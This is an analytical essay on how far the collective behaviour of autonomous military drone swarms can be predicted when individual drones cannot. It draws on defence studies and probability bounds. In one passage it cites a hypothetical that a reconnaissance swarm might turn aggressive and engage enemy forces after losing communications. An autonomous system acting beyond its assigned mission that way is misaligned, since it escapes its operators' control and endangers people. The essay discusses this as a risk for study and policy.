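# Predicting an autonomous swarm as a whole when its individual members cannot be predicted

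## Swarms, agents and what it means to predict them

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate with one another on a shared task without a person steering each one. Armed forces are developing swarms so that a few operators can direct many aircraft. Those operators can no longer predict what a particular aircraft will do, or where and when, but they may still be able to predict what the group as a whole will achieve. Engineers have to show that a swarm is safe, and diplomats are negotiating what people must be able to foresee before they use one. For both, it matters how far a forecast for the group can replace forecasts for its members.

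Ukrainian units commonly send three drones against a Russian trench, one for reconnaissance and two carrying small bombs, according to *AI powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. The operator marks a zone to search and gives the command to engage once the drones spot an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and software on the drones then determines which one releases the bombs and when. Before take-off, the operator may be fairly confident that an occupied trench in that zone will be attacked, but can only guess which drone will drop the first bomb and at what minute.

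The US Air Force had the same problem with more aircraft when it began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones. Planners asked for a flight plan for each drone, but none existed because the drones work out their paths in the air. According to *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, the planners had to shift from "you need a flight plan" to "you need a box". If the point of a flight plan is to keep other aircraft out of the way, a box of airspace does that too, without anyone having to predict each drone's path.

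### What makes a group of drones a swarm

There is no agreed definition of a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli propose defining it broadly as a system of several robots that coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. The number of robots does little to determine whether a system is a swarm. Some of the experts they cite would accept two robots, while others want at least forty. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show, then a world record, but an external computer controlled every drone, so none of them made its own decisions.

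Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, use a much stricter definition. They imagine two forces of 500 drones. One operator runs the Blue drones in scripted formations, and each drone picks a nearby enemy for itself. The Red drones share a picture of the battle over short-range links, assign targets one to one, and have no leader whose loss would stop them. Only Red counts as a swarm under this definition, and as of August 2025 they had seen no real example of one. Bates runs a company that licenses the kind of software Red would need, so there is reason to read the definition as partly a sales pitch, though the contrast is clear.

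The broad definition is more useful for questions about prediction. An agent is one member of a swarm, usually one drone, that senses and acts without step-by-step human orders, and a swarm is a group of agents that coordinate with one another on a shared task. Once the agents start dividing the work, the operator can no longer tell which agent will do what, whether or not one of them leads. *Report on Applied Research Directions and Future Opportunities for Swarm Systems* (Hepworth, Yaxley and colleagues, 2022), a paper for the Australian Army, similarly notes that swarming traditionally meant decentralised coordination but that some modern systems include a central element. The light show falls outside even the broad definition, and anyone with the choreography file could say where each of its 1,218 drones would be at any second.

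### Ways of commanding a swarm

*Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes four arrangements, from the most centralised to the least. They differ in who assigns the tasks, and therefore in how much the human specifies.

Under centralised control, the agents send what they sense to a central planner, which gives each one its own tasks. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli treat the planner as one of the robots in the swarm and compare it to air traffic control. The human gives the planner fairly detailed, tactical instructions. An enemy who destroys the planner can cripple the swarm, so designers may plan for a successor, for instance by passing control to the surviving drone with the lowest tail number.

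Hierarchical control puts "squad leaders" between the human and the rest of the swarm. The human might give each squad a sector and a goal, and the leaders would assign the individual jobs. This works better when communications fail, although orders take longer to reach every member as the group grows.

In consensus coordination, agents exchange messages and agree on an allocation of tasks by voting or by auction. In a simple auction, each drone calculates a bid for a task, perhaps from its distance and remaining battery, and the drone best placed to do the task wins it. The human supplies the tasks and the bidding criteria, but not the allocation. The allocation can change mid-flight when a drone drops out or a new target appears.

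Emergent coordination needs no direct messages. Each agent reacts to its neighbours, as birds in a flock do, or to traces that others leave in the environment. Humans mostly contribute by writing the rules for these reactions before the mission, though they also have some means of influencing the group. Scharre suggests simulated pheromones that make targets attractive and threats repellent. He says the drawback of full decentralisation is that specific actions are hard to know in advance. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli find that even the collective behaviour becomes very hard to predict once agents coordinate in this way, and they know of no general method for deriving group behaviour from individual rules. A swarm whose members are unpredictable may therefore be unpredictable as a whole too.

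Engineers can also limit the choice of behaviours by giving every agent the same pre-programmed library, with options such as "search" or "track", from which a human selects one. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli liken this to a military unit's standing procedures. Nobody knows what situation will arise, but people know roughly how the unit will respond to the situations its procedures cover. That predictability does not extend to events outside the library.

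How a swarm coordinates internally and how detailed the human's order is are separate choices, so central control does not guarantee a predictable swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli conclude that simpler architectures are generally more predictable, but their rankings are relative and assume that everything else stays equal. Scharre points out that a commander can say no more than "find enemy targets" and leave the solution to a central planner or a decentralised group. A central planner produces a list of which drone does what, which emergent coordination never does. Once the list is issued, anyone who can read it can forecast the individual drones, but the commander who gave the order an hour earlier could not have done so.

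### What forces had fielded by late 2026

By late 2026, armed forces had used both small swarms and very large groups of drones in combat, but there was little sign that anyone had used a very large swarm.

The small swarms are Ukrainian. The officer in the Wall Street Journal report said that his unit had used software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that other units had used up to eight. The company had tested it with 25. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) mentions launching dozens or even thousands of drones at once, but the operation it describes used three. A year later, Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems, wrote in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer's software had supported more than 100,000 combat missions, though these may not all have involved several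 drones acting together. In their account, an operator confirms the target and decides whether to engage. This is compatible with the officer's account if the human approves the attack and the software then arranges it.

The large groups are mostly Russian. Russia sends hundreds of Shahed-type attack drones in a single raid, but *Drone Swarms* (Militarnyi, 2026) classes these raids as mass, because the drones generally follow assigned routes and there is no public evidence that they redistribute targets after losses. Some Russian drones now carry mesh radios, which pass signals between aircraft. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes a strike on a Kyiv business centre in which one jet-powered drone circled overhead and relayed the control link for another. A remote pilot was flying the drone that hit the building, so the network connected the aircraft without making them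 agents. Drones can also be agents without being connected. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target with no operator. Each drone of this kind is an agent, but a large group of them would not be a swarm if they did not respond to one another.

Other systems let one person manage many aircraft while central software does the planning. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo drones already in use at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, the system calculates collision-free routes for the whole group, and the operator takes manual control in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The United States is still developing its equivalent for mixed fleets, the Autonomous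 Vehicle Orchestrator, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Liang's *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (2026) reports a claim by China's state electronics group CETC that the country is moving from small demonstrations to systematic deployment. The evidence given is a televised demonstration of a system named Atlas.

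RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank, proposes "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" as the accurate name for current technology. Militarnyi judges that neither side in Ukraine has used autonomous swarms at scale. There is therefore hardly any combat record of what a hundred coordinating drones do in battle, so forecasters must rely mainly on trials, simulations and probability theory.

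### What a prediction is

A prediction is a probability distribution over a quantity, and it must state the quantity, who is predicting it, when, and with what information. The distribution gives a probability to each value the quantity might take, and these probabilities add up to one. We write this as P(Q = q | I), where Q is the quantity, q is one of its possible values, and I is everything the forecaster knows at that time.

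In the example of the three drones and the trench, let Q be which drone drops the first bomb. The probabilities here are invented. An operator who knows only that the two bombers are alike gives each a probability of 0.5 before take-off. An engineer who knows the selection rule and has seen the battery readings might give one of them 0.9. Somebody reading the drones' messages a moment before release would be almost certain. These probabilities differ because each person has different information about the same drones. If Q is instead whether a bomb hits the trench within half an hour, the operator may also be able to give a probability of 0.9.

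The question "Is the swarm predictable?" therefore has no answer until somebody specifies what is being predicted, by whom, when and with what information. Two people who specify these differently can give opposite answers without actually disagreeing, as happens in the literature. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli define predictability of behaviour as how well the operator can tell in advance how the swarm will interpret its instructions and carry out a task. This definition specifies who is predicting and when, but "carry out a task" could refer to each agent's movements or to the finished job. The movements of agents in a decentralised swarm might be hard to predict even if the swarm finds the same number of targets every time. Debates on autonomous weapons often distinguish between technical, operational and outcome predictability, largely in an attempt to specify what is being predicted.

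The definition also makes unpredictability a matter of degree. The operator's forecast of 0.5 for each bomber is calibrated, which means that it matches the observed frequencies. Over many missions, each drone would drop first about half the time. But the forecast is spread too widely to help anyone who needs to know which drone will drop first. When people call a drone unpredictable, they usually mean that the best distribution they can honestly give does not help with the decision they have to make.

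### One hundred drones for one hour

Suppose a mission sends 100 drones into a marked area for one hour. The drones are numbered 1 to 100 and divide the work among themselves in flight. Each has a 0.7 chance of completing its task, such as searching a plot of ground or striking a vehicle.

The 0.7 is itself a prediction that a planner makes before launch, knowing how similar drones did in earlier trials but nothing that distinguishes one drone from another. If drone 37 loses its motor at minute 5, anyone watching its telemetry will lower its chance to zero, but 0.7 was still a reasonable estimate given what the planner knew before launch.

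People may want to know quite different things about this mission:

- **About the total:** How many of the 100 drones complete their tasks? Do at least 60? How much of the area have they searched by the end of the hour?
- **About one drone:** What is drone 37 doing at minute 20, and where? Does it complete its task? Which drone takes the task nearest the northern edge?
- **About limits:** Can any drone leave the area? Can any of them go on acting after the hour is up?

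An answer about the total is a collective-level prediction, because the total belongs to the whole swarm, while an answer about drone 37 is an individual-level prediction. The questions about limits concern bounds, which are restrictions that every agent keeps to whatever else it does. For example, the Perdix drones were meant to stay inside their box. A helicopter pilot flying past the area cares mainly about the bound.

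Predictions about a whole swarm are not always easier than predictions about one drone, because the difficulty depends heavily on how precise the prediction must be. If the area measures four kilometres by five and the planner has no reason to favour any part of it, the chance that drone 37 is over a particular hectare at minute 20 is 1 in 2,000. The chance that it is somewhere inside the area may be close to 1. The position of the swarm's centre at minute 20 is a property of the whole swarm, but forecasting it to within ten metres could be very hard.

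Over many such missions, the number of successes averages 100 × 0.7 = 70, no matter how the drones influence one another. How far a single mission is likely to stray from 70 depends on whether the drones tend to fail separately or together, which can't be determined from the 0.7 alone.

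## Technical predictability, operational predictability and predictable outcomes

In the example of the 100 drones, the planner took the figure of 0.7 from earlier trials. Relying on it means assuming that the drones will do about as well on the mission as they did in the trials. It does not require knowing where drone 37 will fly, or what its attack will do to people near the target. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study of military AI for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats these as three kinds of predictability.

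Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in testing or earlier use. If the drones completed 70% of their tasks in trials and complete about 70% on missions, their technical predictability is high. If the share drops to 40% in fog, and nobody tested them in fog, it is low in those conditions.

Operational predictability is the degree to which people can anticipate the system's individual actions on a mission. In Holland Michel's example, people send a drone into a cave whose layout they do not know, so they cannot predict which passages it will enter or when it will turn back, even if it works exactly as it did in every test.

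Outcome predictability is how well people can anticipate the effects of using a system, given the system, its task and its surroundings. If a drone is sent into a cave only to map it, its users can be fairly confident of getting a map, whatever route the drone takes. If it instead carries explosives and has orders to attack armed people, the effects depend on who is in the cave, and its users may know as little about that as about the cave's layout.

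Holland Michel thinks that some operational unpredictability comes with autonomy. This seems right, since the reason to send an autonomous drone into a cave is that nobody can plan its route beforehand. According to a working paper for the CCW GGE (2019), the UN's group of government experts on autonomous weapons, all such weapons will also remain somewhat unpredictable because they interact with their environment. Limits on the task, time and area can reduce this unpredictability only to some extent. A rule requiring complete operational predictability would therefore amount to a ban on autonomy.

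This unpredictability has limits. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues describe it as a spectrum and note that a machine's hardware and software restrict what it can do. For example, we can predict that the cave drone will not fly for longer than its battery lasts, even though we cannot predict its route.

### Why reliability is a different property

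Reliability is how often a system does its task without failing, regardless of the type of failure. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, a 2019 paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), contrasts it with predictability, which concerns how the system will perform in a particular circumstance.

Suppose that two models of drone each fail on 5 flights in 100. The first fails only when its battery gives out in hard frost and it lands. The second fails differently each time. On one flight it flew out to sea, and on another it mistook a tractor for a tank. The two are equally reliable, but a commander with a weather forecast can avoid nearly all of the first model's failures by keeping it on the ground on cold days, and no similar precaution works for the second. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes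 reliability from predictability because a failure can itself be predictable.

Reliability also differs from technical predictability, although both involve success rates. A drone that succeeds 70% of the time in trials and 70% on missions is technically predictable but not very reliable. One that falls from 95% in trials to 80% on missions is more reliable but less technically predictable. The planner might still prefer the second drone, but could not rely on its trial figures.

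Holland Michel worries about a system that seldom fails but fails in ways nobody foresaw. When UNIDIR announced his later report on data problems in autonomous systems, he described their failure modes as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", and said that this made them unique among complex weapons. "Unique" is probably too strong. The sociologist Charles Perrow had nuclear power stations in mind when he coined the term "normal accidents" for disasters in which nobody does anything wrong. But machine learning does seem to make the problem worse. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) argues that learned models can match or beat people on average and still make errors that look nonsensical to a person. It calls such errors predictable given how the models work, but a user who expects some bizarre mistakes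 still doesn't know what the next one will be.

High reliability can make failures harder to foresee, because it leaves fewer of them to study. If a drone fails on 1 flight in 100, then 2,000 test flights will produce about 20 failures, and engineers may notice that most of them happened over water. A drone that fails on 1 flight in 1,000 is better, but the same number of tests will produce only about two failures, so engineers will learn much less about how it fails.

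### What raises or lowers predictability

Holland Michel lists several factors that affect predictability. Some belong to the system, some to its surroundings and some to its user, so a single measurement at the factory cannot establish how predictable a drone will be in every use. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of the institute's research, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) accordingly say that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable.

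How well a system's development data match the data it meets in use mainly affects technical predictability. A drone trained on pictures of vehicles in summer may do worse in snow, and summer trials will not reveal this. Testing can find some of these gaps, but Spazian and colleagues doubt that it can cover every problem a complex system might meet in a complex environment.

Systems that change are harder to test. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Wallach (2016) told diplomats that each software fix or new feature can alter a system's behaviour in ways that only further testing will uncover. If the system keeps learning in the field, the version in use may differ from the one that was tested. Wallach concludes that retesting such a system is impossible. Engineers could avoid this problem by freezing the software before each mission, but the system then couldn't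 learn during the mission.

Predictability also depends on the environment, the task and the length of the mission. The CCW GGE working paper says that the problems grow as the environment or task becomes more complex, and as the weapon gets more freedom in time and space. A drone that searches one empty field for five minutes has few chances to do something unexpected. The user's knowledge changes the forecast without changing the drone, as it did when the operator and the engineer guessed which bomber would drop first.

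The number of interacting systems is the factor that bears most directly on swarms. Three drones form three pairs, while 100 drones form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950, and in principle a message or movement in any of those pairs could change what a given drone does next. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions within a swarm can create feedback loops and other emergent effects, perhaps especially when the systems rely on machine learning. Emergence, a company that ran a simulated world populated by AI agents, told Verdict that agents which had been predictable in isolation became less so among agents built on other models. The parallel with swarms is loose, since a swarm of identical drones would lack that mixture of models. The claim is also a vendor's observation rather than a controlled result, and the company was arguing that relying on such agents alone is a mistake.

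Adding drones to a swarm makes any one drone's movements harder to forecast, but it may make the swarm's overall result easier to forecast if the drones' successes and failures tend to average out.

### Three kinds of predictability at two levels

Holland Michel's definition of operational predictability refers to a system's "individual actions", which is a little confusing in a discussion of swarms because "individual" describes the actions, not the agents. A single drone's actions are its turns and strikes, while a whole swarm's actions include spreading out, splitting in two or moving on to the next valley. Technical and outcome predictability also apply to either a drone or a swarm. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) allows for a similar range of scales in civilian AI, from one user's query to the whole field. It defines predictability by how far people can anticipate measurable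 outcomes such as performance and safety.

Each kind of predictability can therefore be high or low at each level. The table gives six separate cases, all based on the mission with 100 drones.

| | Drone 37 | The swarm of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical predictability** | High: it searches as fast and as accurately as it did when tested alone. | Low: nobody has tested 100 together. Messages arrive late, several drones search the same plots, and the total area falls short. |
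| **Operational predictability** | Low: it takes whichever plot is free, so nobody knows where it will be at minute 20. | High: the group spreads out from the southern edge and works north, as it always does. |
| **Outcome predictability** | Low: nobody knows which vehicle it will destroy, if any. | High: the swarm destroys about 70 vehicles on mission after mission. |

Technical predictability could also be low for some drones and high for the swarm. Suppose cold weather drains some of the batteries, so that many drones, including drone 37, search less ground than they did in trials. If the others take over the unfinished plots in time, the swarm still covers the area people expected from the trials.

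An individual drone can also be operationally predictable when the swarm is not, at least over different stretches of time. If each drone steers by a simple rule, such as keeping thirty metres from its neighbours, someone who knows where the neighbours are can predict what drone 37 will do in the next second, but may not know whether the swarm will pass to the left or the right of a hill ten minutes later. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found this difficulty with emergent coordination.

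A swarm may have effects that no member has alone. Drone 37's charge might reliably disable one vehicle and harm nobody more than ten metres away. But seventy wrecked vehicles on the only road out of a town could trap the people who live there. A planner could forecast the number of strikes and the damage from each, and still not foresee the trapped residents.

The ICRC paper uses a simpler division. Predictability in the narrow sense is knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, and in the broad sense it is knowing the outcome. The broad sense is close to outcome predictability. The narrow sense is closer to understandability than to operational predictability, since someone could know every rule in the cave drone's software and still not know which passage it will take, because they have no map of the cave.

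### Can less predictable drones make a more reliable swarm?

In a 2022 post for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, argues that the agents in a drone swarm may become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable and robust. He is discussing emergent behaviour, which arises from the interactions between the parts of a system and is hard to predict from the parts alone. His example is the Hunter 2-S, a swarming drone from the Emirati arms maker Halcon. If defenders cannot tell what each drone will do, the swarm will be harder to stop and will achieve its objective more often.

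Trusilo uses this to explain a disagreement about ethical principles for military AI, which usually call for systems to be both predictable and reliable. A critic can object that nobody can predict the individual drones, and a supporter can reply that the swarm is dependable. Trusilo thinks both are right at the level they have chosen to assess. But they are also talking about different properties, the critic about predictability and the supporter about reliability.

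Trusilo claims only that the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable and robust, which does not show that it becomes more predictable. He expects a Hunter 2-S swarm to combine its drones in battle in innovative and therefore unpredictable ways, so by his own account the swarm as a whole remains operationally unpredictable.

Greater reliability makes a swarm's outcome easier to predict only when the swarm is already at least as likely to achieve its objective as to fail. Let p be the probability that it succeeds, so that the variance of this yes-or-no result is p(1 − p). If p is 0.1, a forecaster who always predicts failure is right nine times in ten, and the variance is 0.09. If the swarm becomes harder to counter and p rises to 0.5, it is five times as reliable, but the forecast is no better than a coin toss and the variance is 0.25. As p rises further, the result becomes easier to forecast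 again, and at 0.9 the variance is back to 0.09. Even then, the forecast covers only whether the swarm achieves its objective, not what else it hits along the way.

The argument that unpredictability makes a swarm hard to counter also fails to distinguish the enemy from the swarm's own operators. The swarm benefits because the enemy cannot predict the drones, but its operators might have better information. For example, if the drones make random-looking turns from a list that only their operators hold, the operators can anticipate the turns and the enemy cannot. A swarm that reacts to its surroundings will often surprise both sides, because neither knows in advance what the drones will encounter, but the operators' ignorance adds nothing to the advantage. Similarly, a swarm is more robust if one drone can take over when another is lost. This makes it harder to predict which drone will do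 which task, but the mission continues because the lost drone is replaced, not because the replacement is hard to predict.

Trusilo offers no trial or combat data in the post, so the claim that unpredictable drones produce a more reliable swarm remains a plausible hypothesis. He later discussed the subject at greater length in the *Journal of Military Ethics* (2023). Caprio's *The Interconnectedness of AI Systems* (2025), a paper for the European military organisation Finabel, cites that article in support of a much more worrying possibility, that a swarm on a reconnaissance mission might turn aggressive and engage enemy forces after a sudden loss of communications. This is also hypothetical, but it concerns what the whole swarm does and not just which drone does what. The campaign page *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* treats even the advantage over the enemy as a danger, on the grounds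 that weapons programmed to stay a step ahead of enemy systems are unpredictable by design. Whether that objection is fair depends on whether the weapons are unpredictable to their own operators or only to the enemy.

### "What will an AI system do?"

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as how well people can anticipate what an AI system will do. They call the lack of it the predictability problem. An outcome may follow logically from how the system works and still be part of the problem if nobody could have foreseen it when the system was deployed.

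Unpredictable outcomes include correct ones as well as errors. A swarm told to find as many vehicles as possible in an hour might spend all of it over a scrapyard. Every drone would have done its task without malfunctioning, and the swarm's reliability score would be excellent, but a commander who wanted to find an armoured column would still be surprised. Taddeo and colleagues argue that such formally correct but unwanted outcomes could occur even if design and development were free of errors. This is a strong reason not to treat predictability as a matter of eliminating faults.

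Their definition usefully specifies when the forecast must be made. It is less clear about what the forecast must cover, since "do" is as ambiguous as "carry out a task" in Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's definition, and "system" could mean drone 37 or all 100 drones. Taddeo and colleagues widen the system further by recommending that governance centre on teams of humans and machines rather than on the AI alone. An operator who can redirect the swarm helps determine the result, so a forecast for such a team has to include what the operator will do.

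Under Wallach's more demanding definition, a weapon is predictable if, in the tasks it was designed for, it behaves as people anticipate and this behaviour produces the intended result. Because the definition combines behaviour and result, cases where only one is as expected are hard to classify. The cave drone, for example, may take a route that nobody anticipated and return with the map its users wanted. In Holland Michel's terms, it then has low operational and high outcome predictability, but it is unclear whether it counts as predictable under Wallach's definition. Wallach does allow for degrees of predictability and says that a probability can in theory represent them.

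Wallach also distinguishes predictability from risk, which people often quantify as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences. To use invented figures, suppose a small armed drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrongful strike that would kill two people, while an autonomous ballistic missile has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a wrongful launch that would kill 100,000. The expected number of deaths is 0.002 for the drone and 0.1 for the missile, or fifty times as many. By this measure, the missile is far more dangerous even though it is much less likely to go wrong. Wallach wanted states to ban such missiles outright, and thought the risks supported a broad prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons, with perhaps a few exceptions. Blanchard and colleagues use the same reasoning to suggest that a highly unpredictable system might be acceptable under certain conditions if its actual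 impact is negligible.

The multiplication requires a probability, however, and nobody can estimate one for a failure they have not thought of. Wallach's own list of reasons why complex systems fail includes misjudged low probabilities and "black swans", high-impact events that nobody had recognised as possible. Blanchard and colleagues respond by assessing the knowledge behind an estimate as well as the estimate, including how relevant the data are and whether experts agree. A failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for a single drone might be based on many thousands of flights. The same probability for a swarm of 100 would probably have to come from a simulation, so its users should trust it less.

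## How unpredictable agents can produce a predictable total

Each of the 100 drones has a 0.7 chance of success, so together they complete 70 tasks on average. The likely deviation from 70 in a single mission is easiest to calculate when the drones are independent, meaning that learning whether drone 12 succeeded would not change the planner's forecast for drone 37.

### Why independent errors cancel

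Give each drone a score of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The variance of one score, its average squared distance from the mean, is p(1 − p) = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance of the total is the sum of these individual variances plus a term for each pair of drones. That term is positive if the two drones tend to succeed or fail together, and zero if they are independent. For N independent drones the variance is therefore Np(1 − p), and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the mean, is its square root:

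√(Np(1 − p)) = √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 4.6

The planner can forecast 70 successes, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. The total will be between 61 and 79 on about 96% of missions, and at least 60 on about 99%.

The result for drone 37 remains as uncertain as before. Even someone who learned that exactly 70 drones had succeeded would still give drone 37 a 0.7 chance of having succeeded. About 3 × 10²⁵ different sets of 70 drones could be the successful ones, and they all give the same total. The most likely single pattern is that all 100 drones succeed, but its probability is only about 3 in 10 quadrillion. Patterns with about 70 successes are each less likely, but there are so many of them that together they account for nearly all missions.

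The standard deviation grows with the square root of N, while the mean grows with N itself. Relative to the mean, the spread therefore shrinks as the swarm gets larger:

| Independent drones | Expected successes | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 38% |
| 100 | 70 | 4.6 | 6.5% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 14.5 | 2.1% |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 45.8 | 0.65% |

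Averaging does little to make the total predictable for the teams of three drones that Ukrainian units use. It helps more in larger swarms, although their totals deviate further from the mean in absolute numbers.

The drones need not be equally reliable. If half of them have a 0.9 chance of success and half a 0.5 chance, the mean is still 70 and the standard deviation falls slightly, to 4.1. However, a larger swarm of worse drones may not be more predictable. If a planner replaces 100 drones that succeed 70% of the time with 200 cheaper ones that succeed 50% of the time, the expected total rises to 100, but the relative spread also rises, from 6.5% to 7.1%. *Split over n resource sharing problem* (2026) simulates a similar trade-off, comparing the area covered by one capable robot that never fails with the area covered by groups of simpler robots, whose failure rate rises with group size.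 When the failure rate rose gently, groups of 1,000 consistently did better than the single robot, while small groups eventually fell behind it. When it rose more steeply, robots dropped out earlier in the run.

The formula also treats 0.7 as exact. If the planner estimated it from 100 test flights, the estimate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Allowing for this raises the standard deviation of the total from 4.6 to about 6.5 for 100 drones, and from 14.5 to about 48 for 1,000. More test flights would reduce this error, but more drones would not, because every drone's forecast uses the same estimate.

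### How unlikely a large miss is

A standard deviation describes typical misses. To limit the chance of a large one, the planner can use an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it for independent quantities X₁ to X_N, each of which must lie between a lower limit aᵢ and an upper limit bᵢ. If S is their sum and E[S] is the expected value of that sum, then for any t greater than zero:

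P(|S − E[S]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²)

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, and Σ means the sum over all the agents. Each drone scores 0 or 1, so every bᵢ − aᵢ is 1 and the sum in the denominator is N. The success rate differs from its mean by at least 10 percentage points when the total differs from its mean by at least 0.1N, so the bound is 2 exp(−0.02N). For 100 drones this is 0.27, and for 1,000 it is about 4 in a billion. For three drones it is greater than 1, so it gives no information, since no probability exceeds 1.

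The bound is conservative. For 100 drones that each have a 0.7 chance of success, the true probability of missing by 10 or more is about 4%, far below 27%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a higher figure because it has to hold for every possible success rate, so a planner can use it without knowing how likely each drone is to succeed or whether the drones are alike.

But it does require independence. If a shared software fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of grounding all 1,000 drones, that chance alone is more than 200,000 times as large as 4 in a billion. The 4 in a billion figure covers only missions ruined by independent bad luck, and a real swarm of 1,000 could fail much more often for other reasons.

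### When the agents interact

Drones in a swarm coordinate, so their successes are rarely independent. If drone 12 searches a plot quickly, it may take over the next plot from drone 37. Colin McDiarmid's inequality extends the argument to such cases. The random inputs, such as motor faults, sensor errors and random choices, must be independent, but the drones' resulting actions need not be.

Zhao, in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*, sets out the inequality as follows. Let Xᵢ be the random input to agent i, and let f be the function that turns all the inputs into the collective result. For a swarm, f would include every message, bid and change of course that follows from the inputs. Suppose that changing Xᵢ, while leaving the other inputs alone, can never change the result by more than cᵢ. Then:

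P(|f − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / Σcᵢ²)

One of Zhao's examples can be adapted to drones. Suppose that 100 drones each independently pick one of 100 plots at random. On average, they will miss 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 36.6 plots. Because the choices are independent and changing one changes the number of missed plots by at most 1, the chance that this number is at least 20 away from its mean is at most 2 exp(−8), or about 0.0007. This bound holds even though whether one plot is missed is not independent of whether another is, since a drone that goes to the first cannot also go to the second.

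The proof treats the inputs as if they were revealed one at a time, with the forecast updated after each. In the mission with 100 independent drones, the forecast starts at 70. It rises to 70.3 if the first drone succeeds and drops to 69.3 if it fails. The rise is smaller but more likely, so the average change is zero. The same is true of every later step, and no step is large. The final total can be far from 70 only if many steps happen to go the same way.

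Interaction can make the steps larger. Suppose four other drones rely on each drone for navigation, so that one motor fault could spoil five tasks. Each cᵢ is then 5, and the bound on a miss of 10 points becomes 2 exp(−0.02N/25). The bound for 10,000 of these drones is the same as for 400 independent ones.

Anyone who applies McDiarmid's inequality to a swarm makes several assumptions:

- The inputs are independent. Weather that affects every drone, or an enemy who jams them all, violates this unless the planner treats it as one more input, and then its cᵢ may be as large as the whole mission.
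- Each limit cᵢ holds whatever the other inputs are, including on very unusual missions. Zhao gives a related inequality that can use smaller limits, based on how much an input changes the expected result.
- The rules of the mission stay the same. The drones can react to events, since their reactions are part of f, but new software or a new order halfway through creates a different f.
- The planner has some other way to find the mean. The inequality limits the distance from the mean without giving the mean itself. Zhao points out that mathematicians can prove such a result "without even knowing where is the mean", which would be little comfort to a commander.

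How much a single robot's failure affects the swarm depends heavily on the surroundings. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) tested this in simulated swarms of 5, 10 and 20 robots, with gradually worsening faults in 20%, 40% or 60% of them. In open spaces, a motor failure could cripple the affected robot but make little or no difference to the others. Faulty robots affected healthy ones more in confined spaces, or when the robots had to maintain links to a fixed point. Robots that broke down before reaching a narrow corridor sometimes even helped the rest by leaving it clearer. A value of cᵢ measured over open fields could therefore be quite wrong for a street.

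### Feedback that corrects the total

Averaging works because errors happen to cancel. A swarm can also actively correct its errors, for example when a free drone detects an unsearched plot and goes there. Such correction can work even if the errors are not independent.

Suppose a commander wants 70 vehicles destroyed and has 130 drones, each with an independent 0.7 chance of destroying one. The swarm sends them in turn, checks each result, and stops at 70. It will fall short on fewer than 1 mission in 10,000, so the total is almost always exactly 70. The number of drones used varies instead, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of about 6.5. The swarm needs spare drones, enough time, and an accurate count. If it mistakes burning decoys for destroyed vehicles, it will stop too early.

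Hindes, Stantchev and colleagues (2025) analysed a more decentralised kind of correction in *Target-density formation in swarms with stochastic sensing and dynamics*. In their model, agents try to spread over an area in a pattern they all know, with more agents in some patches than in others. From time to time, an agent estimates how crowded its own patch and one randomly chosen neighbouring patch are. If the neighbouring patch seems at least as short of agents, relative to the pattern, as its own, the agent moves there. The estimates contain random errors, and agents can knock one another into the next patch.

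For a very large swarm, a set of ordinary differential equations gives the density of agents in each patch over time, without following any individual. In simulations of 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 agents, larger swarms matched the equations' prediction more closely. The analysis also shows that when the pattern varies only mildly from patch to patch, the swarm settles into the same density wherever its agents start, and any such pattern takes about the same time to form.

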